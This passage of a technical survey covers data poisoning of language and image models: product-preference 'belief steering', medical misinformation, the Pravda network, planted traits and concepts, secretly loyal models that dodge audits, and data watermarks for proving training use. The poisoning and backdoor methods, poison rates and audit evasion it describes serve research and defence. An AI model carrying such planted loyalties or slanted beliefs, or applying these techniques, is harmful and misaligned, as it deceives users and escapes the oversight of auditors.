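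The researchers chose three pairs of competitors (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, Pfizer and Moderna) and tried to make models favour the first of each pair. For each pair they wrote 60 questions, with answers that praised the favourite for qualities such as comfort or safety. They put 40 of these questions and answers in the pretraining data and kept the other 20 for testing.

They scored the models much as in the 2024 experiment, by the share of test questions for which a model assigns a higher probability to the answer that favours the attacker's choice than to an alternative. Here the alternative is the same answer with the names swapped, so "Citroën offers better comfort than Renault" becomes "Renault offers better comfort than Citroën".

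The two answers contain the same words, so a difference in length or writing quality can't explain a high score. A model with no preference would score about 50%, and the unpoisoned models scored between 51% and 57%.

The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and each learned from about 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. The table shows how far the poison raised the score above that of an unpoisoned model of the same size, in percentage points averaged over the three pairs:

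| Parameters | Before fine-tuning: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% | After fine-tuning: 0.001% poison | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 9.5 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 15.1 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 18.7 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

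Raising the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 0.1% hardly increased the shift in the largest model. At the lowest rate, 0.001%, larger models shifted more before fine-tuning, perhaps partly because they trained on more text and so saw more poison. The smallest model saw about 26,000 tokens of poison at that rate, and the largest saw about 520,000.

Larger models also kept less of the effect after fine-tuning. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest only 14%. The test had only 60 questions across the three pairs, so a shift of 2.6 points is equivalent to fewer than two answers changing. The shifts that remained in the two largest models were all positive, but they are small enough to be partly chance, and they didn't rise steadily with the amount of poison.

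The table shows results for poison that imitates a chat between a user and an assistant. Graf and colleagues also tried questions and answers marked "Q:" and "A:", and the same text with no labels, which would be harder to filter out. Before fine-tuning, all three formats worked about equally well. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled text had no effect on the largest model. In the later agent experiment, ordinary prose outlasted imitation chats. The two results may not conflict, because the unlabelled text here was still a question followed by an answer.

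Belief steering may still work in large models. The largest model here is tiny by current standards, and in the 2024 experiment, preferences persisted through post-training in models with up to 7 billion parameters. That experiment used about twice as many poison tokens as the largest model received here, which may account for some of the difference. Commercial developers also do far more post-training than either group did, which could weaken the effect further. The score comes from a forced choice between two prepared answers, so it doesn't show whether the model would mention Citroën to someone who asked for advice on buying a car.

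### Which poison survives rewriting

Belief steering does have an advantage over backdoors when developers clean their data. Some developers have a language model rewrite scraped web pages in better English before training on them. Graf and colleagues imitated this by asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase poisoned pages, paragraph by paragraph, in the style of Wikipedia. They tested the four kinds of poison from the 2024 experiment on 257 to 310 documents each:

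| Poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it survived |
|---|---|---|
| Belief steering | The claim that one product is better | 65.3% |
| Gibberish | The trigger and the random characters | 1.2% |
| Prompt theft | The question repeated word for word | 1.0% |
| Compliance with harmful requests | The trigger | 6.7% |

Rewriting changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning. Random characters and most triggers mean nothing, so the rewriting model drops them, but it usually keeps a meaningful claim, such as that Boeing is better than Airbus. In the last kind of poison, 70% of the harmful answers also survived, but few kept the trigger meant to set them off. A developer who rewrites all of its web text would therefore remove most backdoors with odd triggers but leave about two thirds of the slanted claims.

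### False medical claims

Some false claims are dangerous because people act on them. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, added medical misinformation to The Pile, a popular public collection of training text. A US government patient-safety summary of the study reports that even a small amount of this misinformation produced harmful models that could compromise patient safety.

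How much poison such an attack needs probably depends on the subject. Alber and colleagues counted how often The Pile mentions the medical concepts they attacked and those they left alone for comparison. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure appeared most often, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. Someone who wants to discredit one medicine therefore has much less unpoisoned text to outweigh than someone who wants to change what a model says about blood pressure.

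Much of The Pile's medical text comes from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers where strangers can't just post comments. But Carew, who summarised the research for physicians, expects the problem to matter more as predatory journals multiply. These journals will print almost anything for a fee, so attackers could use them to get false claims into a respected source. Carew also considers the experiment's use of only one dataset a significant limitation.

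As with a subpopulation attack, ordinary benchmarks can miss this kind of damage because few of their questions are likely to concern the medicine under attack. Multiple-choice questions also don't test whether a model volunteers bad advice in a longer answer. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade-press summary, recommends going beyond conventional benchmarks and using biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relationships between medical concepts such as medicines and diseases. A program can compare each answer with the graph before a patient sees it. This could catch a false claim caused by either poisoning or an ordinary mistake, but only if the graph covers the subject.

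### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of belief steering outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the sites carry no original material, only content republished from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, suggested in February 2025 that the network was aimed at chatbots more than human readers, and called this "LLM grooming".

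A month later NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) reported in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* that the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) replied in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, that the danger was much smaller. They gave 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, running each one four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. Eight percent of the answers cited a Pravda site, and most of these included a caution that the claim was unverified or disputed.

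The two audits differ partly in what they counted. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and of using obscure prompts designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards. NewsGuard didn't publish its full list of prompts or its coding rules, so outsiders can't check how much this inflated the figure. The lower figure is uncertain because it rests on few prompts. Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers, and as few as two prompts could account for all of them. Neither figure describes ordinary use, since both groups asked about claims they already knew to be Kremlin disinformation.

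Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds mostly poor sources and uses them. If grooming had worked, they argue, chatbots would cite Pravda for many kinds of prompt. But all 34 citations came from NewsGuard's prompts or from the researchers' own questions about very specific claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. None came from the researchers' three prompts about widely debunked claims.

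This is good evidence that users will rarely come across Pravda by accident, but weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation. A propagandist who understood data voids would aim for them, because there are few honest pages on an obscure subject to compete with. The tactic would then work because of the void, but someone would still have filled it deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that somebody may create a void on purpose, and an article in Lawfare argues that chatbots repeat falsehoods because of both accidental exposure and deliberate attempts to corrupt them.

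Data voids also explain the citations better than they explain the false answers. Copilot produced nearly all the citations, while Gemini produced most of the false answers. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim, so the other 17 false answers must have had some other basis. Alyukov and colleagues think the chatbots are unlikely to have simply made up the claims, because several gave the same false answers. The chatbots might have found the claims on other websites or learned them in training, but the audit can't show which.

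### Live search or training

People arguing about Pravda often confuse two ways a false claim can reach a chatbot's answer. The chatbot may find the claim on a web page while answering, or the model may have learned it in training. Only the second is data poisoning. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) refers to training data in its headline but quotes NewsGuard as accusing the network of "deliberately infiltrating the retrieved data" of chatbots, which more naturally means the pages they look up.

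A tester could check whether a chatbot found a false claim through web search or learned it in training by turning off search and asking again. Dates can also help, since a model can't have learned in training about a story that appeared after its training data ended. The source affects the remedy, because an operator can block a website from search results at once, but removing a false claim from the model's parameters can require expensive retraining.

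*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl, a source of training data, had archived about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. This shows that the pages are available to developers, but not that any model has trained on them. Each monthly crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, so even if a single crawl contained all 40,000 pages, they would be about 0.002% of it. That is near the lowest poison rate Graf and colleagues tested, but they devoted all their poison to one pair of companies at a time, while Pravda's pages cover many subjects.

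To find out what a model had learned, DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it could continue the text. This large Meta model has had no post-training, so it simply continues whatever it reads. Its training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so DFRLab could not test whether it had memorised them. It tried other propaganda instead, with mixed results:

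- The model reproduced almost word for word an article from January 2023 by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived the article at least 17 times that year.
- It could not reproduce anything from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian operation known as Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.
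- It reproduced none of the articles from Glassbridge, a group of pro-Chinese websites. Their pages load the text with a program that Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run, so the archive holds only empty pages.

The Glassbridge result suggests that luck and web design matter a good deal. The RT result proves that at least one piece of propaganda got into a major model's training data, perhaps through copies on other sites. But a model that can reproduce an article from its first sentence may still give the correct answer when someone asks about laboratories in Ukraine, because its training data also included other accounts. DFRLab didn't test this, so its prediction that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly skew" future answers goes beyond its evidence.

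The prediction is more plausible for languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues also warn that a poisoner could more easily saturate the data in such a language, and its speakers may have fewer other models to use.

### Planted attitudes, traits and concepts

An attacker who can alter fine-tuning data can change more than which of two products a model prefers. For example, the *ToxScreen* collection from Hughes and colleagues includes models that are negative about a famous person. When asked about Tesla's factories, one poisoned model complained about the owner's broken promises and erratic management. The training data paired such answers with neutral answers to similar questions about other subjects, to confine the hostility to one person. For most models in the collection, 10% of the training data was poisoned, which is far more than an outsider could usually supply.

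Altered training data can also change a model's manner on every subject. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, gave Llama-3.1-8B traits such as overconfidence, cheerfulness, formality and avoidance of conflict. For each trait, they rewrote the answers to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning dataset. They then altered 5% of the preference data so that the preferred answer showed the trait and the rejected one was neutral. This induced every trait they tried, though how often each appeared depended on the questions.

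Bhalla and colleagues planted the traits to test ways of removing them. One is *inoculation prompting*, in which the developer adds an explicit instruction to show the trait, such as overconfidence, to the training prompts. The model can then learn to be overconfident when instructed rather than in general, and the developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. This and two other methods greatly reduced the traits. Deleting the offending words from the training data was less reliable for broad traits, probably because a trait like cheerfulness isn't confined to a few words. All these methods require the developer to know which trait to look for.

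A poisoner may also want to corrupt a model's understanding of a particular concept. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) tried this on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train such models on public datasets of worked solutions. The researchers altered the reasoning in 10 of a dataset's 1,000 solutions and left every question and final answer unchanged. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the dataset and asked it 100 new questions on the target subject.

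In one test, the attackers tried to teach the model the false idea that only molecules like benzene have aromaticity, a property that makes certain ring-shaped molecules unusually stable. The misconception appeared in 34.3% or 43.0% of answers, depending on how they worked it into the solutions. In another test, they altered solutions to chemistry problems to make the model exaggerate how anonymous a virtual private network (VPN) makes its users, and it did so in 22% of answers about online privacy. By comparison, an advertisement for an invented chemistry textbook appeared in 79% of relevant answers.

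Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that false concepts are harder to plant than a textbook recommendation because they contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Longer reasoning didn't reliably correct the errors. When the researchers let the model write 2,048 tokens of reasoning instead of 512, the concept attack's success fell by 12%, but the mistaken reasoning returned when they allowed 4,096 or more.

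The model trained to exaggerate the anonymity of VPNs also did better on three reasoning benchmarks than the model the attackers started with. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, its score rose from 78.0% to 88.2%. These gains came from the other 990 solutions, which would have taught the model to reason even if the poison had been left out. The higher scores could still persuade a developer to keep the dataset, as in the BenchDoor attack.

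### Loyalty to a person or organisation

The most ambitious proposed goal is a model that serves someone other than its user or owner. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) defines a *secret loyalty* as an undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a specific actor, such as a government or a company executive. This position paper argues for research and reports no attack of its own.

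In a summary of the paper, Kwon and colleagues describe loyalties by how broad their triggers are and how widely the resulting behaviour can vary. A loyalty may activate only in response to a password, or the model may look for opportunities in every conversation. Once the loyalty is active, the model may do one fixed thing or choose whatever would help the actor most. A loyalty that is narrow in both respects is an ordinary backdoor.

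Researchers have demonstrated only fairly narrow versions. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to favour one politician, and the models did so in about 70% of the relevant conversations. Kwon and colleagues call it an open question whether current methods can produce the broader kind. *AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but expects that they may gain both in the near future. It also doubts that poisoned pretraining data could create a sophisticated loyalty, because that may require more precise changes to behaviour than such an indirect method allows. The small and mostly temporary preferences in Graf and colleagues' models give this doubt some support.

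A model can also favour an actor when nobody has attacked it. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's founder, before it answered political questions. According to Kwon and colleagues, xAI said that it had not intended this and that the behaviour arose from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Finke and Casper (2026) report in *Corporate Loyalty* that some AI systems also play down controversies about their own creators. An auditor who found a model favouring someone would therefore need other evidence, such as the training data, to show that somebody had poisoned the model.

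## Marking data to prove that a model was trained on it

Developers rarely disclose their training data, which hinders both auditors who suspect poisoning and photographers, writers and dataset publishers who suspect that someone has trained a model on their work without permission. Those who publish work can alter it slightly beforehand, so that a model trained on it carries a mark that a statistical test can detect. Work marked in this way is called *radioactive data*.

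The owner uses a poisoner's methods but wants the resulting model to work normally, unlike someone who makes images useless for training. If P is the marked data, the owner's objective is

$$J(P)=\Pr\big[\text{the test detects the mark in }\theta^*(P)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{err}(V)$$

with the added condition that the test almost never detects the mark in a model that did not train on P. A backdoor attacker loses nothing if an unpoisoned model happens to respond to the trigger, but an owner with an unreliable test could accuse an innocent developer.

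### Shifting each class in a secret direction

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea for image classifiers in *Radioactive data*, named after the radioactive tracers used in medicine. Let φ(x) be the d features that a classifier computes for an image x. The classifier's last layer has a list of weights w_i for each class i, and it outputs the class with the largest dot product w_i·φ(x).

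For each class, the owner draws a random direction u_i in feature space and keeps it secret. The owner then uses a network of their own to find a slightly altered version x̃ of each image that minimises

$$-\big(\varphi(\tilde x)-\varphi(x)\big)\cdot u_i+\lambda_1\|\tilde x-x\|+\lambda_2\|\varphi(\tilde x)-\varphi(x)\|$$

The first term rewards features that move along u_i. The second keeps the image close to the original, and the third stops the features from moving far in any direction. No pixel may change by more than 10 brightness levels out of 255, and the labels stay correct.

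Each training step on an image from class i adds a multiple of the image's features to w_i. The features of every marked image include a little of u_i, so w_i gradually turns towards u_i. Images from other classes have no consistent component along u_i to cancel this.

The developer will usually train new feature layers too, and a direction in one network's feature space means nothing in another's. The owner therefore runs ordinary, unmarked images through both networks and finds the matrix M that best converts the owner's features φ₀ into the suspect model's features φₜ. If W contains the suspect model's weights for all classes, then

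$$W\varphi_t(x)\approx WM\varphi_0(x)$$

so each row of WM is one class's weights translated into the owner's feature space. The owner can now compare row i with u_i, though this requires access to the suspect model's parameters.

### How unlikely a chance match is

The owner measures the match by the cosine c of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the model never trained on the marked images, its weights have no connection with u_i, and c is the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, nearly all random directions are almost at right angles to any fixed one. For τ ≥ 0, the exact probability is

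$$\Pr[c\ge\tau]=\tfrac12\,I_{1-\tau^2}\Big(\tfrac{d-1}{2},\,\tfrac12\Big)$$

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, which most statistical software can compute. The cosine has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/d.

ResNet-18 has 512 features, so the standard deviation is 1/√512, or about 0.044. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore about 4.5 standard deviations from zero, and a random direction would have a cosine at least that high only about 3 times in a million. This probability is the *p-value* for the class.

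The owner drew the directions independently, so Fisher's method, which SpamBayes uses to combine word scores, can also combine the p-values of C classes. For a model that did not train on the marked data,

$$Z=-2\sum_{i=1}^{C}\ln p_i$$

follows a chi-square distribution with 2C degrees of freedom. Suppose ten classes each have a p-value of 0.1, which is unremarkable for one class. Z is then about 46, and the combined p-value is about 0.0008. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a slight alignment in each can add up to overwhelming evidence.

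### How much marked data the test needs

Sablayrolles and colleagues marked part of ImageNet using a ResNet-18, then trained networks of four designs from scratch. The table gives the combined p-value as a power of ten, so −5 means one in 100,000:

| Suspect network | 1% of images marked | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | −4.9 | −12.6 | −48.8 | below −150 |
| ResNet-50 | −6.9 | −12.3 | −50.2 | −131.1 |
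| DenseNet-121 | −5.4 | −11.6 | −41.2 | −138.4 |
| VGG-16 | −2.1 | −4.5 | −13.0 | −33.3 |

Two public networks that had not trained on marked images had p-values of 0.15 and 0.51, as expected. The marks lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, because the weights still point mainly in their usual direction even when half the images are marked.

One per cent of ImageNet is nearly 13,000 images. These results also assume that the owner knows the rest of the developer's training set. Sablayrolles and colleagues also used a network trained on ImageNet to mark 10% of Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of scenes, and got a p-value of about 0.0005. This result is a better guide to what an outsider would need, but very few photographers own a tenth of a large dataset.

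### Reading a mark from the model's answers

An owner who can only send images to a model can check whether its loss is lower on marked images than on unmarked ones. Sablayrolles and colleagues could detect marks this way only when at least 20% of the training images were marked, and the comparison has no rigorous significance test. They had more success training a second network to imitate the suspect model and examining that network's weights. With 2% of the original images marked, the p-value was about 0.001. But this method requires a great many queries and the suspect model's full list of probabilities for each one.

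A backdoor is easier to check from outside. In 2020, Li and others proposed *backdoor watermarks*, in which the owner plants a trigger in the dataset and later tests whether it changes a suspect model's answers. This also leaves every honest user of the dataset with a backdoored model. Li and others therefore proposed an "untargeted" version in 2022, in which the trigger doesn't lead to one chosen wrong answer, so someone who discovers it has less control over the model. In 2023, Guo and others proposed marking models so that they correctly classify certain difficult images that other models misclassify.

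A test can still be unreliable when its watermark is less harmful. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) point out in *Data Taggants* that tests for backdoor watermarks assume, without proof, that a trigger will barely affect a model that wasn't trained on the marked data. When Sablayrolles and colleagues planted a backdoor using a pattern of random noise, the model was more confident on images with the pattern about 90% of the time. But any other random noise had the same effect, so the result couldn't show whose pattern the model had learned.

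*Data Taggants* replaces the trigger with *keys*, which the owner never publishes. Each key is an image of random noise with a randomly chosen label. The owner slightly alters ordinary images that already have a key's label, using the gradient matching from *Witches' Brew*, so that training on them has a similar effect to training on the key. This is close to a targeted attack, except that the target is an image nobody would need to classify.

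The owner then shows the K keys to the suspect model and counts how often the correct label is among its top k guesses. With |Y| possible labels, an innocent model includes a random label with probability q = k/|Y|, so the p-value for m successes is

$$p=\sum_{z=m}^{K}\binom{K}{z}q^z(1-q)^{K-z}$$

ImageNet has 1,000 labels, so if a key counts as right when its label is among the model's top ten guesses, q is 1%. A model that wasn't trained on the marked data would then get nine of ten keys right with a probability of about 1 in 10¹⁷.

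Bouaziz and colleagues altered 0.1% of ImageNet, or about 1,280 images, and trained vision transformers on the dataset. On average, the models got 87.5% of the keys right, and they were as accurate on ordinary images as models trained without the marks. When only 0.01% of the images were altered, the models got 5% of the keys right, which is too low to prove that they were trained on the data. Standard tools for detecting poison flagged altered images about as often as unaltered ones.

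The researchers drew 20 keys and kept the ten whose alterations they expected to work best, so the remaining labels were no longer strictly random. This hardly matters for the strongest results, because even nine matches among all 20 keys would happen by chance less than once in 6 trillion tries.

The method is much less reliable when the developer uses a different kind of network from the one used to make the marks. When the marks were made with a ResNet and the suspect model was a vision transformer, or the reverse, the suspect models got about one key in ten right. Bouaziz and colleagues report p-values of about 0.02 or lower for most of these cases by combining the results of four suspect models. A data owner would usually have only one suspect model, and almost 10% of models that were not trained on the data would match at least one of ten keys by luck. Bouaziz and colleagues also leave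 open whether the marks survive when a developer mixes the dataset with others.

### Traps and random strings in text

Mapmakers have sometimes drawn streets that don't exist to catch people who copied their maps. In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) similarly inserted made-up sequences of text into books, then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters from scratch. For long sequences repeated many times, their test had an AUC of 0.75. Given one trap the model had trained on and one it had not, the test would correctly tell which was which three times in four, compared with half the time by guessing. This is evidence of memorisation, but a weak basis for accusing a developer of training on a particular book.

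Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, obtain a proper significance test by choosing the inserted text at random. The owner draws a random string s and adds it to every document in a collection, perhaps hidden in the code of a web page. To test a model, the owner draws many more strings r from the same distribution and compares the model's loss f on each with its loss on s:

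$$p=\Pr_r\big[f(r)<f(s)\big]$$

If only 3 of 10,000 other strings have a lower loss than the owner's, the p-value is 0.0003.

Marking more documents lowers the loss on s, but marking more than about 200 has little further effect. Longer strings also help, because the average loss over many characters varies less from one random string to another.

Wei and colleagues also tried an invisible mark that replaces some letters with Unicode characters that look identical. A secret random seed determines which letters are replaced in each word. Readers see no difference, but a language model receives different tokens. In a collection of 256 documents, the mark was about as strong as a random string of 20 characters. Unlike random strings, it became weaker when several owners used the same method, because the model was trained on many odd spellings of each word and each owner's versions stood out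 less.

To test the idea on a large model, the researchers looked for random-looking strings already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They used *hashes*, strings of letters and digits that a program computes from a file and that programmers often post. They could tell fairly reliably that BLOOM had been trained on a hash if it appeared at least 90 times in the training data of 341 billion tokens. Some of the longest hashes, with 128 characters, gave extremely strong results after only 12 appearances. Two other hashes appeared often but gave weak results, because most of their appearances were in the same document.

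The figure of 90 is encouraging for small publishers, but it is a rough estimate from a few dozen hashes. It also uses a threshold that would wrongly flag about 5% of models that were not trained on the marked data, which is far too lenient for a serious accusation.

A developer can find and delete a repeated string. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, avoid this by keeping the secret out of the training text. As in *Data Taggants*, they optimise other text so that training on it teaches the model a secret response to a secret prompt. They report that poisoning less than 0.005% of the tokens gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁵ in language models pretrained from scratch, with no loss of benchmark performance. The optimised text still has to get past the developer's other filters.

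Companies can mark the text their language models write. The usual method uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the model choose green ones slightly more often. *Building Intelligence Identification System via Large Language Model Watermarking* (2024) describes how a second model fine-tuned on this text picks up the same preference, which can be detected by counting green tokens. This could expose a competitor who trains on a chatbot's answers without permission. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) say in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that the effect is detectable with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked.

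### Why the mark has to be random

Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that membership inference, which needs no marks, can't prove that a commercial model was trained on an owner's data. An owner using this method checks whether the model's loss on an article is suspiciously low. To judge that, the owner must know what the loss would have been if the developer had left the article out. Researchers can estimate this with shadow models, but an owner can't retrain a large commercial model and doesn't know what else was in its training data.

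Owners might instead compare the article with others that the model can't have trained on, such as those published after its training data ended. But newer articles mention newer events, so a model may predict them less accurately even if it trained on neither set. Comparing only articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces this problem, but it also limits the test to a few weeks of articles, which the developer may never have collected.

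Another suggestion is to compare a published text with its unpublished drafts. Zhang, Das and colleagues show why this fails by imagining that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a far higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because its training data would include reviews, news and encyclopedia articles about him. Rezaei and Liu (2022) found in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that membership tests often flag records that merely resemble one in the training data. A developer accused on the basis of such a test could demonstrate these false matches to a judge.

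A random mark avoids these problems because the owner knows exactly how it was chosen. Suppose a newspaper adds a random nine-digit number to an article, drawn from a set 𝒳 of a billion possibilities. If the model did not train on the article, its parameters don't depend on which number the newspaper drew. It may have strange preferences among numbers, but whatever they are, only k numbers can be among its k favourites. The chance that the newspaper drew one of them is therefore

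$$\text{false-positive rate}\;\le\;\frac{k}{|\mathcal X|}$$

If the newspaper's number is among the 1,000 that the model ranks highest, the chance of a false accusation is at most one in a million. The owner doesn't need to know anything about the training data or train another model. The same reasoning justifies the tests for radioactive data and *Data Taggants*, where the random choices are directions and labels.

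The guarantee holds only if the mark has no other effect on the training data. A nine-digit number hidden in a web page meets this condition if nobody quotes it. If other websites copy the article and its number, the test can show that the model trained on some copy, but not that the developer took the article from the newspaper.

### Removing, diluting and forging marks

Most marks survive ordinary training better than deliberate attempts to remove them. Sablayrolles and colleagues acknowledge that a statistical analysis of the features would probably reveal their secret directions. A developer could also replace lookalike characters with normal letters in a single pass over the text. A program that keeps only a page's visible text would drop hidden strings even if the developer wasn't looking for them.

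Developers routinely delete duplicate text, which could remove traps that rely on repetition. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore proposes "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly. It argues that filters strict enough to remove text that resembles human writing would also remove useful data, but concedes that someone looking specifically for traps could remove them. Rewriting is probably a greater threat to random strings, since almost no poison made of random characters survived it in Graf and colleagues' test.

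Wei and colleagues did not test whether their marks survive fine-tuning, and most commercial models are heavily fine-tuned. Differentially private training would also weaken the marks. A negative test result is therefore poor evidence that a developer did not use the data.

Large training sets dilute marks, but the effect seems smaller in larger models. When Wei and colleagues trained a model of 70 million parameters with 256 marked documents, the mark weakened as they added other text. In a model of 410 million parameters, the loss on the mark hardly changed, presumably because larger models memorise more. These experiments used at most 12 billion tokens, so the BLOOM result is better evidence for large models. Image marks have so far needed to cover a fixed share of the dataset, which is much harder for someone who owns little of the data.

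Harm to the model is a minor concern for most of these methods. Lookalike characters may be an exception, because they break common words into rare fragments, which could make the text less useful to developers who have permission to train on it. They could also stop readers from finding words by searching.

The false-positive guarantee protects developers from chance matches, but not from dishonest owners. Someone could test a million random strings on a finished model, pick the one with the lowest loss and claim to have chosen it years earlier. That string would appear to have a p-value of about one in a million. A court could guard against this by requiring the owner to have deposited the mark with a third party before publication, or to show that it appears in an independent archive of the web page. Even honest owners need a stricter threshold if they test many marks or models, since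 some tests will produce low p-values by chance.

A dishonest owner could also put the same mark elsewhere, such as in public comments, and then claim that a developer had trained on their book. The deposit would therefore need to list every document that carries the mark, and the developer would need a chance to search for other copies.

### Evidence in court and the right to opt out

Several lawsuits depend partly on what a model was trained on, including those brought by Getty Images against Stability AI and by the New York Times against OpenAI and Microsoft. In the cases that Zhang, Das and colleagues and Wei and colleagues describe, the evidence comes from the models' answers, not from planted marks. The New York Times relied on ChatGPT reproducing long passages from its articles. Zhang, Das and colleagues consider this sound evidence if the passage is long and unpredictable and the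 prompt doesn't give it away. They are more sceptical of authors who sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could summarise their books, since a model could learn the plot from Wikipedia.

Few owners can use reproduced passages to prove that a model was trained on their work, because models rarely memorise a text that appears only a few times. A mark could help these owners, but only if they added it before the developer collected the work. They also need suitable access to the model. Wei and colleagues' test requires the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which commercial services often restrict, and the strongest test for radioactive data requires the model's parameters. A court might have to order the developer to provide this access.

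A 2019 European Union copyright directive lets rights holders opt out of commercial text and data mining, and a mark could show that a developer ignored an opt-out. Wei and colleagues expect marks to matter less where the law makes developers disclose their training data, though owners could still use marks to check whether a disclosure is complete. Even a conclusive test would not settle a copyright case in the United States, where a developer can admit to training on a work and argue that this was fair use.

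## How the amount of poison needed depends on the goal

Attackers who want to lower a model's overall accuracy generally need to control at least a few per cent of its training data. Some backdoors have worked with less than a thousandth of one per cent. The table compares results for the main goals covered so far. The figures for gibberish come from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

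| Goal and example | Inputs affected | Trigger | Attacker's task after deployment | What a tester could notice | Poison and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin a spam filter: SpamBayes dictionary attack | All wanted mail | No | None | Missing mail | 1%, 101 messages; 36% of wanted mail misclassified |
| Lower accuracy: gradient cancelling on CIFAR-10 | All | No | None | Lower accuracy | 3%, about 1,500 images; accuracy down 13.7 points |
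| Make images useless for training: unlearnable examples on CIFAR-10 | All | No | None | Very low accuracy | 100%, 50,000 images; accuracy down to 19.9% |
| Weaken robustness: Tao's attack on CIFAR-10 | Slightly altered images | No | Alter the inputs | Poor results in a robustness test | 100%, 50,000 images; accuracy under attack down from 47.0% to 35.4% |
| Misclassify one photograph: *Witches' Brew* on ImageNet | One | No | None | Almost nothing | 0.05%, over 500 images; 8 of 10 attempts worked |
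| Harm one group: CIFAR-10 cluster | One cluster | No | None | Errors in that group, if tested separately | 0.5%, 126 images; group's error rate up 74 points |
| Impersonate someone: sunglasses backdoor | Any face with the glasses | Yes | Add the glasses | Nothing without the trigger | 0.01%, 57 images; about 90% success |
| Expose a training record: *Truth Serum* on CIFAR-10 | One record | No | Query the model | An error on that record | 0.03%, 8 copies; 59% of members found |
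| Insert a chosen word: PoisonForge | One kind of task | No | None | The same word in many answers | 1%, 10 examples; 57.7% of answers |
| Gibberish: language model with 13 billion parameters | Prompts with the trigger | Yes | Get the trigger into prompts | Nothing without the trigger | 0.00016% of tokens, 250 documents; attack worked |
| Favour products or false claims: four-goal pretraining experiment | Questions about 100 chosen pairs | No | None | One-sided answers about those pairs | 0.1%, 100 million tokens; up to about 25 points |
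| Prove that a model used a dataset: *Data Taggants* on ImageNet | Secret key images | No | Query the model with the keys | Almost nothing | 0.1%, about 1,280 images; 87.5% of keys matched |

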